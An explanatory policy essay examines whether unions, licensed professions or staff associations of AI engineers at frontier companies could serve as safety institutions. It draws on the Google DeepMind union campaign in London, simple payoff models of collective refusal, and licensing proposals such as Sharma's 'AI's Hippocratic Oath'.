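# Could Unions or Professional Bodies of AI Engineers Work as Safety Institutions?

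## What a safety institution does and why AI staff might form one

A small number of companies build the most advanced AI systems. The researchers and engineers at these companies ("AI staff") are employees, so if one of them thinks a model is unsafe, the employer still decides whether to release it. AI staff could try to change that by organising as a union, a licensed profession or a looser association, and using the organisation to hold their employers to safety norms. Doctors, civil engineers and airline pilots have all tried something similar, with uneven results.

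Until recently the idea had little to do with the technology industry, where unions are rare. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites official US figures showing that 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to a union, compared with 10% of workers in other occupations. By late 2026, staff at several frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, were showing interest. Google DeepMind employees in London have applied for a ballot on a union (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026), and one of them told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic are becoming more open to organising. Some AI staff also have a pressing reason to want a say, because many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that anyone can safely release their employers' strongest models, according to more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI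 employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

The people now organising do not all mean the same thing by safety. Joshua Carroll is a Google product manager who organises for the Tech Workers Coalition, a grassroots group that teaches technology workers how to organise. In KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions*, he says he got involved because of the use of Google's technology in Israel's war in Gaza. The DeepMind staff who spoke to Steinhorn worry about automated killing and surveillance, and one of them thinks that colleagues in the United States care more about AI as a threat to human survival. An organisation formed around one of these worries will not necessarily act on the other. But both concern third-party safety, meaning the safety of people other than the workers, unlike a campaign for better chairs or shorter shifts.

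AI staff have one obvious qualification for safety work: they see the models first. In a 2024 letter reported by The Hill, current and former employees of AI companies described themselves as "among the few people who can hold them accountable" while there is no effective government oversight. But seeing a danger is only a small part of what a safety institution has to do.

### Five functions

A safety institution is a lasting body that can set safety standards, find breaches, protect the people who report them, and stop or punish the breaches. It must also keep doing this when the employer or the state would prefer it didn't. Other fields offer familiar examples of each of these five functions.

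1. Set a standard. A building code fixes how many exits a theatre must have, so that nobody has to argue the point with the owner on opening night.
2. Detect a breach. Hygiene inspectors walk into restaurant kitchens without notice, because a kitchen that the staff scrubbed for an appointment proves very little.
3. Protect the person who reports it. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which strips out the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach that a pilot reports this way.
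4. Stop or punish the breach. A building inspector can halt work on a dangerous site, and a medical regulator can strike a doctor off the register.
5. Hold out under pressure from employer and state. In 2006 two anaesthetists withdrew on ethical grounds from an execution in California. The state could find no other licensed professional willing to give the injection, and it called the execution off.

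One body need not do all five. A union might protect people who speak up while a government agency imposes penalties. But the functions depend on each other, and in AI there are gaps. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. Where nobody has set a standard, an employee can see something alarming and have no breach to report. Contracts make speaking up harder still. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind over its military work, published an employment agreement that barred staff for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend such clauses after Liguori publicized hers. That is a gain for the third function, but Liguori achieved it by resigning, and not many people can repeat that.

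### Unions, professional bodies, licences and staff associations

The forms of organisation open to AI staff differ in whom they have power over.

A union is an organisation of employees that bargains with their employer and can call a strike. To bargain, it needs recognition, which means the employer accepts, voluntarily or because the law requires it, that the union negotiates for a group of staff. The scope of bargaining is the set of subjects the law requires the employer to discuss. An employer that must discuss pay may have no duty to discuss which models it trains. A union also has limited power over its own members. In the United States, it can expel someone who works through a strike, but that person will generally keep their job. British law doesn't allow a union even to expel a member for this.

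A professional body sets standards for an occupation and may admit, discipline and expel members, but it does not bargain with their employers. How much expulsion matters depends on whether people need to be members to work. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large international society of computer scientists, has a code of ethics and can expel members who violate it. But nobody has to join it to write software for a living, so a member who leaves or is expelled can keep working as before.

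A licence changes that, because it is legal permission to practise an occupation and the authority that grants it can withdraw it. A surgeon who loses their licence cannot go and operate at another hospital. The licence also constrains employers, since a hospital that lets an unlicensed person operate is breaking the law too. In many licensed occupations the members write and enforce the rules themselves, which is called self-regulation. This raises the suspicion of capture, where a professional body serves its members, their employers or the government instead of the public.

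A staff association is a voluntary group of employees or scientists without bargaining rights or licensing powers. It can embarrass a company in public, and its members can agree to leave together. If a member backs out, the only penalty is colleagues' disapproval. But the association can form without anyone's permission and can recruit across rival companies in a week.

Unions and staff associations both depend on leverage, meaning the harm AI staff can do to an employer by withholding work or leaving. Licensing depends much more on the law.

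### The developer's social dilemma

An employee who objects to a project can already refuse to work on it, but the standard argument for an organisation is that management can ignore or replace employees who object on their own. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a company building a tool to guide hiring decisions. Late in the work, its developers notice that the tool discriminates against minorities, and that fixing this may make it perform worse. They tell management, which ignores them or threatens to replace them.

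The three researchers define a social dilemma as a situation in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but doing so would hurt each individual so much that they refrain. They identify three parties with different interests in AI development. Society wants ethical AI, the company wants profit and survival in its market, and the developer wants first to stay employed and only second, as a member of society, ethical AI. The paper presents an argument, with no survey or experiment. Its hiring example generalises from developers who approached the researchers at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs. This evidence doesn't show how common the dilemma is, though the logic is easy to recognise.

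Strümke and colleagues say that the case differs from the usual tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture by each grazing too many animals. A herder chooses how many animals to graze, while a developer follows instructions from an employer who can hire a substitute. They also expect little from placing ethicists inside development teams, because the ethicists are employees who could lose their jobs too.

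Companies face the same dilemma, because one that slows down on its own may lose ground to its competitors. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that staff there understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible (Fortune (2026) carried his criticism). Someone who accepts that theory may believe that refusing makes the world less safe, since less careful people will finish the work. Strümke and colleagues think the solution has to start with developers, because if no company can find developers willing to do unethical work, no company will be tempted to pursue it. That would follow if nearly every capable developer held to the same norm, which would be hard to achieve.

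### What refusing costs, alone and together

Suppose two developers are working on a product that both consider unsafe. The company can replace one of them in time for the launch, but not both. In this invented example, the job is worth 100 to each developer. If the product launches, each developer's share of the harm to the public is 30. If both refuse, the product stops and they keep their jobs because the company needs them, but each loses a bonus worth 10. The table shows the result for one developer.

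| | The colleague builds | The colleague refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer builds | 70 | 70 |
| The developer refuses | −30 | 90 |

A developer who refuses alone loses the job and changes nothing, since a replacement finishes the product. Both developers do best if they refuse together, but one who is unsure whether the other will refuse has good reason to keep building. If *p* is the chance that the colleague refuses, the expected payoff from refusing is 90*p* − 30(1 − *p*), which exceeds the 70 from continuing to build only when *p* is above five-sixths. Two developers who agree entirely about the danger can therefore both keep building because neither is confident enough that the other will refuse.

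A second difficulty, in larger teams, is that people can leave the refusing to others. Suppose fifty people work on the product and thirty refusals would stop it. Once thirty have refused, the other twenty can stay at work, keep the bonus and still benefit from the product being stopped. If too many people count on being among those twenty, fewer than thirty will refuse and the product will go ahead. The table also leaves out the rest of the public. The product might do them 10,000 worth of harm without changing any number in the table.

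A union can make refusing alone less ruinous, for instance by winning a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, which the London staff want in their agreement. With that right, a lone refuser would lose the bonus but keep the job, and end up with 60 instead of −30. Refusing is then the better choice whenever *p* is above one-third. A union can also hold a strike ballot, which tells everyone how many colleagues are ready to act before anyone has to. The post *Unions for AI safety?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively), raises the idea of strikes that hit several AI companies at once, which would ease the fear of helping a rival. The right to refuse does not stop the product, which still launches if the colleague keeps building.

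A licence changes the incentives of the person who builds. Suppose that a developer who loses it loses 300, the value of the rest of a career, and that the product plainly violates the profession's code. Building then brings 70 minus 300 times the chance of being struck off. Once that chance passes one in three, building is worse than the −30 that comes from refusing alone, so the developer refuses whatever the colleague does. Any licensed replacement has the same reason to refuse, because the job is worth 100 and the expected loss is more than that. This is the mechanism behind Strümke and colleagues' claim that a licensed developer would run little risk of being replaced. It needs a code that forbids the product and a body that catches offenders reasonably often. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that large technology companies might "support" the organisations that write the codes and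 so shape what the codes forbid.

An association tries to raise *p* without changing the penalties. In July 2026 staff of rival companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees backed it, which let worried staff see that others shared their concern. But Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the signatories. Employees take little risk in signing a statement that their boss has also signed, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would refuse to work. A conditional pledge would be stronger evidence. If people promise to walk out only once, say, 60% of their colleagues have promised the same, nobody who signs has to walk out alone, provided that the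 others keep their word.

The least certain number here is the 30. If it is below 10, developers are worse off refusing together than building, and a union or association would have nothing to coordinate. In the discussion under *Unions for AI safety?*, one participant points out that workers often act to make their own conditions safer, but much less often over harms that don't directly affect their work, such as air pollution. A reply to another forum post, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, doubts that workers care more about safety than management does. A real catastrophe would harm AI staff along with everyone else, which is a reason to set the number higher for them than for workers at a polluting factory. But the number still depends on what AI staff believe, and many of them may believe the product is safe.

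People who have thought about this fall roughly into four camps. Some want a union, because it can protect people who speak up and can stop work. Others want a licensed profession, like medicine, so that employers cannot simply replace someone who refuses with someone who will comply. A third camp favours staff associations, public letters and pledges to resign, which can start now and include staff from different companies. The fourth camp, the sceptics, argues that the public should not rely on AI staff for its safety at all. They disagree about how hard AI staff are to replace. Curi describes top researchers as extraordinarily scarce, while in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine discuss how AI itself has eroded the leverage of technology workers. They also disagree about whether the law lets staff bargain or strike over what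 their employer builds, whether organised workers will use their power to protect strangers, and whether a profession will punish its own members. Finally, they disagree about whether any of these approaches can work when a rival company, a foreign laboratory or a government wants the work done anyway.

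## The case for a union of AI staff

Supporters of a union believe that AI staff have great power but may soon lose it. In May 2026 the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, urged researchers at the leading companies to think carefully about how to use their position before AI can do their jobs. By November the blogger Scott Alexander had also made the case in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*.

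### Why a union and not a resignation

The argument begins with the scarcity of AI researchers' skills. Lovely points to pay packages as high as a billion dollars, which companies would hardly offer if they could find the same skills elsewhere. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management worries so much about losing researchers that it has not laid anyone off in years. Other technology workers are less secure. JS Tan, who organises them, told Blanc in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (2026) that employers have taken a much harder line with staff since about 2022.

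Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes some top researchers who worry that their bargaining power will shrink as AI automates more of their work. That is a reason to use that power now to secure something that lasts longer, such as a contract. But an American union contract typically runs for a few years, and then the staff have to renegotiate it with whatever leverage they have left.

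*What if AI safety employees unionised*, a 2026 post on LessWrong (a forum where people discuss AI and rationality), explains why threatening to quit rarely works for a single researcher, even one who is hard to replace. A researcher might join a company because of its safety commitments and tell the new boss which broken promise would make them leave. If the company breaks that promise a few months later, the researcher can threaten to quit, but one departure is unlikely to reverse a decision the company has already announced. The researcher can also stay and promise to quit next time, but the boss now has less reason to believe it. If several hundred colleagues make the threat together, the company could lose a whole research programme.

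Someone who resigns on principle also loses any bargaining power over the company, as one participant in the discussion under the post observes. Strikers come back to work, so they can make the same threat over the next model. They can also start small, with a one-day stoppage for example, whereas a person acting alone has few options between complaining and leaving.

The last part of the argument is that a company can drop a voluntary promise once keeping it becomes expensive, whereas the other side can enforce a contract. Lovely's main example is DeepMind. When its founders sold it to Google in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much, because Facebook would not accept an independent ethics board. Google agreed that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology and that an ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence, meaning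 AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The board met only once, in 2015.

This example is awkward for the argument because, by Lovely's account, Google accepted these terms as clauses in the deal, and a contract can also fail if nobody is willing to enforce it. The founders, by then senior people at Google, tried to break away in 2017 but stayed after Google raised their pay and their staff's. A union might be harder to buy off, since it answers to hundreds of members and its officials don't own Google shares. But many of its members do, and Google could offer them a raise as well.

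Another worry is that AI staff want to go faster than their bosses. *Unions for AI safety?* replies that the union need not be more cautious than the shareholders, as long as a company that has to bargain with its staff is more cautious than one that doesn't. That is plausible if the union can only object to risky steps, because each objection is another chance to catch a mistake. But staff who own shares might object to a delay, and then bargaining would make the company less cautious. So whether a union makes the company more cautious depends a lot on which decisions the contract lets it contest.

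Another participant in the same discussion warns that companies may start screening out applicants who seem likely to slow things down. A union contract would do little to prevent this, because it mostly protects people the company has already hired.

### Clauses that would serve safety

Ordinary union contracts already contain much of what AI staff would need. A participant in the LessWrong discussion lists examples including dismissal only for just cause, protection for unvested shares, and strike funds. The London staff want a right to refuse work on moral grounds and an independent ethics body, which are less common.

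| Provision | What it does | Safety function it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | The employer must show a good reason for a dismissal, usually to an outside arbitrator | Protects people who report a breach |
| Moral refusal | An employee can decline a project on ethical grounds and keep the job | Protects the person who refuses; stops the work only if enough people refuse |
| Independent ethics body | People outside management review the company's projects | Sets standards and detects breaches; can stop them if its decisions bind the company |
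| Protected vesting | Staff keep earning their shares during a strike, or keep them after an unfair dismissal | Protects people who report a breach; helps staff hold out under pressure |
| Strike fund | The union pays members while they are on strike | Helps staff hold out, which makes the threat to stop work more credible |

A just-cause clause would matter most in the United States, where employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. Suppose an engineer tells the board that a team skipped a safety test, and a month later the company dismisses the engineer for "poor communication". The company may never have to defend that reason unless the contract has a just-cause clause, which would require it to present evidence and allow an arbitrator to order it to take the engineer back. British law already restricts unfair dismissal, so the clause would add less in London.

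Protected vesting could be one of the most useful clauses for safety. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that arrive in instalments over several years. Someone with $4 million of shares vesting evenly over four years would forfeit $3 million if they lost the job after one year. According to the LessWrong post, staff with this much at stake can be expected to put up with small infractions. One reader found this point so discouraging that they are now less favourable to organising AI staff at all.

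High pay helps a strike fund less than it seems to, because it raises the wages the fund has to replace as well as the dues coming in. *Unions for AI safety?* suggests that well-paid AI workers could help a union "punch above its weight". But if members pay 1% of their salary in dues and the union saves all of it, a year of dues covers between two and three working days of full pay, whether they earn £40,000 or £400,000. High earners do have savings, though, so they can strike for longer with less money from the fund.

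The clause on the ethics body needs the most careful drafting. DeepMind's first board shows that a company's agreement to have such a body is not enough. The clause would have to specify how often the body meets, who appoints its members, which documents they can see and what happens if the company ignores them. Some staff would prefer to take part in the decisions themselves. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports a DeepMind researcher's view that employees could regain leverage through a seat in ethics reviews, in deployment decisions or even on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Staff in a deployment review would probably notice more than outsiders, because they know which tests the company ran and which it skipped.

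A contract could also limit gagging clauses such as DeepMind's lifelong ban on disparaging the company. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), staff objected that the ban could silence warnings about AI safety, and Google said it would ease the terms for new hires. Staff won this concession without a recognised union, but Google could reinstate the ban for the next group of hires. A union agreement could require the company to negotiate first.

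In Britain, however, a collective agreement is not legally enforceable unless it says in writing that it is. Terms that concern an individual, such as protected vesting, can become part of each person's employment contract, and the employee can then go to court over them. A term creating an ethics body would be harder to enforce this way. If Google stopped calling the body's meetings, the union might have to threaten a strike.

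### The Google DeepMind campaign in London

If the London campaign succeeds, DeepMind will have what Nolan describes as the first union at a frontier AI company. In May 2024, before the union drive, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to stop supplying its technology to military users and to set up a body to prevent such use in future. In February 2025 Google instead removed a public commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made that commitment in 2018 after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, defended the change by citing geopolitical threats and the need to work with governments. The union drive dates from Google's decision, according to WIRED's reporting, which Bot Mutiny summarises.

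The Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite were also trying to organise Google's British staff more widely, over more ordinary grievances. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the 2023 layoffs, repeated reorganisations, and concerns about pay and disciplinary procedures. The unions took a joint claim to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on recognition disputes. The committee published documents on the claim in its *CAC Outcome* (2025).

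The DeepMind campaign became public in the spring of 2026. In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite a letter of protest from more than 600 employees. Days later the CWU and Unite wrote to management asking for recognition, and gave it ten working days to respond.

Only CWU members at DeepMind voted, and 98% of them backed the request for recognition. Several headlines wrongly announced that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise. Nolan notes that there was no vote among employees in general, and CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) also describes a vote of its own members. People who have already joined a union are the most likely to want their employer to recognise it, so the 98% is poor evidence of what other DeepMind staff want.

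Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that the staff want the Israeli and American militaries to stop using Google's AI. They also want Google to restore its commitment on weapons and surveillance, and they ask for an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

Google rejected the request on 19 May. It declined to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" but offered to meet the unions through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, as Muvija M (2026) reported in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*. The rules allowed 20 working days for talks, or longer if both sides agreed. The talks did not lead to recognition. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative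 box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to employees for and against a union.

On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, asking it to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. It was a good time for unions. The Employment Rights Act 2025 had lowered some of the hurdles to recognition in April. In October the same Act gave unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

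The *CAC Annual Report 2024 25* explains that before any vote, the Central Arbitration Committee decides whether to accept an application, which it usually does, and then invites the two sides to agree on the bargaining unit, the group of staff for whom the union would negotiate. The unit's exact size depends on how the two sides or the Committee define it, which helps to explain why reports differ on the number of people involved. WIRED gives roughly 1,000, in product-focused roles, the CWU says more than 1,000, and Steinhorn says 1,200. These figures are close enough to describe the same group.

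That line can be contentious. The CWU's technology branch, to which the DeepMind members belong, is also seeking recognition for British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The two sides there could not agree on how to treat managers, and the Committee scheduled a hearing, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). The same dispute at DeepMind could matter for safety, because if the unit left out senior researchers who lead teams, the union would not negotiate for some of the people Google would find hardest to replace.

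As of 1 December the ballot had not taken place. Steinhorn wrote that day that staff would vote soon, but reports of the November application gave no date for the Committee's decision, and the organisers expected a ballot only "in the coming months". The union will win if more people vote yes than no, and the organisers hope that over half the staff will take part. The process can be slow and end in defeat. In May 2025 the CWU applied to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and more than a year later the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) ruled against it.

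Winning union recognition would oblige Google to negotiate, but probably not over military contracts. DeepMind already argues that staff may bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* names only those subjects. The staff would need another way to press their ethical demands.

### The research strike

One option is a "research strike", as DeepMind staff call it, in which they would stop the work most likely to improve core products such as Gemini. They would keep making minor updates to avoid detection, according to a Guardian report that Lovely quotes.

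An ordinary strike at an AI company could interrupt the service because these systems need continuous maintenance, as former DeepMind researcher Sofia Liguori told Steinhorn. A research strike would slow the next model without disrupting service for current users. That makes it attractive to people who worry about how fast AI is advancing, since the delay is useful even if management concedes nothing.

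A secret strike relies on research often failing anyway. Suppose one experiment in ten produces a real improvement, and each researcher runs ten experiments a quarter. An honest researcher will have no successes in about a third of quarters, so a manager can't easily tell bad luck from a strike. But fifty researchers would normally produce about fifty improvements a quarter, and if they produced none, everyone would notice. The strike can therefore stay secret only if few people take part, in which case it would do the company little harm.

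Secrecy causes other problems too. Strikers can't easily see how many colleagues have joined them, so they lose the reassurance that a strike ballot provides. Management can't give in to a demand if it doesn't know that anyone is on strike. The staff would have to announce the strike to get anything in return, and managers would then look for the people involved. Managers might also begin to doubt what those people tell them about a model's faults, which would be bad for safety.

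### From military contracts to catastrophic risk

The campaign mainly aims to limit military use of Google's AI, and it is unclear how much of it would carry over to the risk of a future system causing a catastrophe. But the organisers' ambitions are fairly broad. In a November email to all British staff, they asked for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed", and they hope employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will follow their example.

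The clauses on just cause and protected vesting would transfer easily, because they would help an engineer who reports a dangerous model as much as one who reports a weapons project. The right of moral refusal would transfer less well. Someone who objects to a military contract can move to another team, but someone who thinks the next general-purpose model is itself dangerous may find that nearly every team is working on it. The military campaign has a milder version of this problem, because the Pentagon uses the same Gemini models that many of the staff help build.

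Slowing down a model is also a much bigger demand than dropping a contract. If a strike would cost the company £200 million, it would make sense for the company to give up a £100 million contract to avoid the strike, but not to accept a delay that costs £5 billion. Lovely accepts something like this limit. He thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign with the Pentagon, but he doesn't expect them to dissuade their employers from building AI that makes human workers obsolete.

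Support for the union might not extend to action on safety either. People who joined because of Gaza have not agreed to strike over a safety test. One DeepMind researcher told Lovely in late 2023 that staff "don't talk about long-term risk… in the office", though that is one person's impression and is now three years old. Staff elsewhere may feel differently. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that concern about human extinction could be enough to start a union movement in the United States. The same employee said that some people at Anthropic are interested in organising because they fear the company's governance would centralise power.

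A union whose members disagree about extinction risk could still agree on procedure. It might demand, for example, that the company release no model until the staff who tested it have sent their findings to the ethics body in writing. That might delay each release by a week or two, a small enough concession for a strike threat to win. Members who care mainly about surveillance would also have reason to vote for it, since the same findings could show how well the model tracks people.

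## The case for a licensed profession of AI engineering

A licensing law could bind every AI company in a country, because none could lawfully use unlicensed engineers for the work the law covers. A union agreement binds only the employer that signs it. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Chinmayi Sharma, 2025) develops the licensing idea in the most detail.

Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, begins with the AI tools that developers rushed out during the Covid-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. Developers built hundreds within months and finished some within four weeks. One review she cites examined 62 of these models and found none fit for clinical use, yet hospitals had already begun using such tools. A doctor who made such basic errors could face a malpractice claim, and she thinks AI engineers should too. She doubts anyone else will stop them, because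 regulators lack the expertise and people who sue technology companies rarely win.

### Who would need a licence, and who could take it away

The licence would cover people who build commercial AI products. Sharma wants Congress to create a single federal board to issue it, since AI products cross state lines. The board would first have to decide what counts as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but she leaves the board to decide whether compiling the data or testing the model would too. That choice matters for safety because testers are often the first to see a dangerous fault, and without a licence they would have none to invoke when resisting an order.

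Applicants would need formal training and proof of competence. Once licensed, they would have to follow technical and ethical standards written by the board and the professional associations. Sharma thinks the existing codes lack substance. Her model for new standards is the DSM, the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing research, testing draft standards in the field and inviting public criticism.

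Discipline would usually start with a complaint from a colleague or a member of the public. The board would investigate, hold a hearing in serious cases and choose a penalty, such as a fine, compulsory training, a period of monitoring or loss of the licence. Both sides could appeal.

AI developers work in large teams, so it is often unclear whom to discipline. Sharma draws on the case of a Kansas City hotel walkway that collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. The main engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part of the design, but the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer who approved the final design with their seal was responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise make whoever gives an AI product its final approval responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

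The licence would also change how courts judge an engineer's conduct. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, but in a malpractice case it must compare the defendant's conduct with the customary practice of the profession, which expert witnesses describe. An engineer who followed the profession's standards would therefore have a good defence if the product later hurt someone.

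The malpractice standard would also help an engineer resist a boss. Sharma gives the example of a hospital that wants a doctor to see twice as many patients a day but can't insist if that would force the doctor to commit malpractice. In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), a shorter version of the proposal, she calls the licence a "trump card" on development decisions. She expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, which would give managers a financial reason not to order a breach of the standard.

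Licensed professions also tend to protect their own interests. Sharma accepts that they may lower their standards, fail to enforce them or keep newcomers out. She also accepts that American medical boards discipline too few doctors because they lack money and staff. She proposes giving the AI board adequate funding, making its disciplinary process more transparent, appointing lay members and letting a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. Antitrust law already puts some limits on boards that restrict competition.

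She also suggests a board with equal numbers of practising and non-practising AI engineers. This is a weak safeguard, since someone who left an AI company last year counts as non-practising and may still own shares in it. Giving enforcement to a federal agency would do more to stop engineers from shielding each other, but it would also let the government pressure them.

None of this can start without legislation, and Sharma's proposal is still a long way from a bill. David Evan Harris, a policy adviser whom she thanks in the article, raised it at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

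### A register of developers or a single signature

Strümke and colleagues, who described the developer's social dilemma, want a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. National organisations modelled on medical societies would keep a register of these developers, and the members would write the professional code. Legislators would make the licence compulsory but would not control the code's content, an arrangement the researchers hope would protect it from governments as well as companies. They say little about who would hear complaints, and they admit that professional codes may have less effect than they believe.

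*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes licensing far fewer people. The law would require an "AI Architect" to approve certain AI systems during development, before deployment and again after any substantial change. Only people on a professional register could call themselves AI Architects, but everyone else on the team could work without a licence.

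Their case rests partly on which professions must carry insurance. The three computer scientists, from University College Dublin, looked up Ireland's 229 regulated professions in a European database and found that 69 must be insured against claims by people they harm. All 69 deal with health, safety or people's rights, and AI can damage all of these. The survey helps show when governments think a profession needs regulating, but it doesn't show that regulating one makes the public safer.

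A protected title achieves little unless the law also reserves some work for the people who hold it. NiFhaolain and colleagues note that every Canadian province and territory restricts the title "software engineer", but that each controls the work differently and regulators have struggled to separate software engineering from ordinary software development. Reserving the right to sign off on work is simpler, because it is clear whether, for example, a registered architect has signed.

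| | Sharma | Strümke and colleagues | NiFhaolain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | People who build commercial AI products | Developers of medium- and high-risk AI | The person who signs off the system |
| Who writes the rules | A federal board and professional associations | National organisations of developers | A regulatory body that the law creates |
| What happens to offenders | The board can revoke the licence, and victims can sue for malpractice | They can lose the licence | A court can strike them off, and victims can sue for negligence |
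| What protects someone who refuses | The profession's standards override the order | Other developers follow the same code | The employer cannot lawfully dismiss them for it |

Concentrating responsibility in one signature makes the scheme cheaper and easier to enforce, but it also means that a company has to win over only one person. NiFhaolain and colleagues would begin by requiring an architect's approval for any AI system the government buys. That avoids licensing a whole industry at once, but the companies building the most capable models could decide they don't need the government's business.

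BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, already awards chartered status. After the scandal in which the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers on the evidence of faulty software, BCS promised to discipline any member who had broken its code. But it admitted that "we can't stop people from practising", as Business Biscuit reported. It wants the government to turn chartered status into a licence, renewed regularly, for key areas such as AI. According to Futurescot, BCS has also proposed that chief executives share accountability, so that engineers don't take the blame for decisions made above them.

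The public seems to support the idea. YouGov polled 2,202 British adults for BCS in the summer of 2025, and 85% agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a register and follow an independent code. For high-impact AI roles the figure was 82%, according to Global Government Forum's *UK public sector IT professionals should be held to same high standards* (2025). But it is easy to agree with a pollster that professionals should meet high standards, and BCS would gain from compulsory registration. The report also concentrates on technology in public services rather than on the companies training the most capable models.

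### A model that fails its safety test

Suppose a company requires a new model to refuse at least 99% of requests for help with making a biological weapon. In the last test before launch, it refuses only 93%. A manager tells the engineer in charge of the release to ship the model on Monday and fix the fault later. If the job doesn't require a licence, the engineer can refuse, but the manager can give the job to someone else that afternoon.

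Now suppose the law requires a licensed engineer to approve the release, and the profession's standards forbid approving a model that has failed a test of this kind. The engineer can refuse in writing and cite the standard. The manager can't use an unlicensed replacement, and a licensed one would have to accept responsibility for the whole model with the failed test on file. In the first section's example, a one-in-three chance of losing the licence made building the worse choice, and anyone who approved this release could easily face a higher chance than that.

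The company might dismiss the engineer anyway. Under the Irish proposal, the engineer could sue for wrongful dismissal, but such a claim usually results in compensation, months after the model has shipped. Sharma relies more on the engineer being able to take the licence to another employer or start a company.

If the engineer gives in and signs, a colleague can complain to the board before the model has hurt anyone. Anyone it does hurt can sue for malpractice, even if they were never a customer of the company. Sharma expects the standards to require documentation, much as doctors have to keep notes, and the engineer's records would help show where the work went wrong.

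The manager could still get around the licence by commissioning a different test and hoping the model passes, or by asking licensed engineers one after another until somebody agrees to sign. Malpractice law tolerates minority opinions if responsible experts support them. That tolerance is useful in a young field, but here it would let the engineer who signs argue that the failed test exaggerates the danger. The standards would need to specify which test counts and who runs it before anyone knows the result.

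The manager also risks less than the engineer. A malpractice claim might cost the company money, but the manager has no licence for a board to revoke. BCS's proposal for chief executives would fill this gap if it included a personal penalty serious enough to deter them.

### Is AI engineering ready to be a profession?

All of this assumes that AI engineers can agree on standards and enforce them. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that they can. By then, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of them close to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that such principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

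Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. A company may build a system for an insurer to use on its customers, who may want something quite different from what the insurer and the developer want. The developer's main duty is to its shareholders. Ethical decisions in AI therefore become a contest between interests, whereas in medicine they are more of a joint search for what is best for the patient.

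Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and the profession's rules have changed repeatedly since, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and American research rules followed the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis. AI developers come from many disciplines, have no comparable shared history to learn from, and may never find out whom their systems harmed.

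Hospitals turn principles into decisions through tested methods, including ethics committees, peer review and a stock of earlier cases. A developer told to make a system "fair" has to choose between several conflicting meanings of the word. Researchers have tried methods for designing systems around such values, but mostly in universities, where there is no pressure to release a product before a competitor does.

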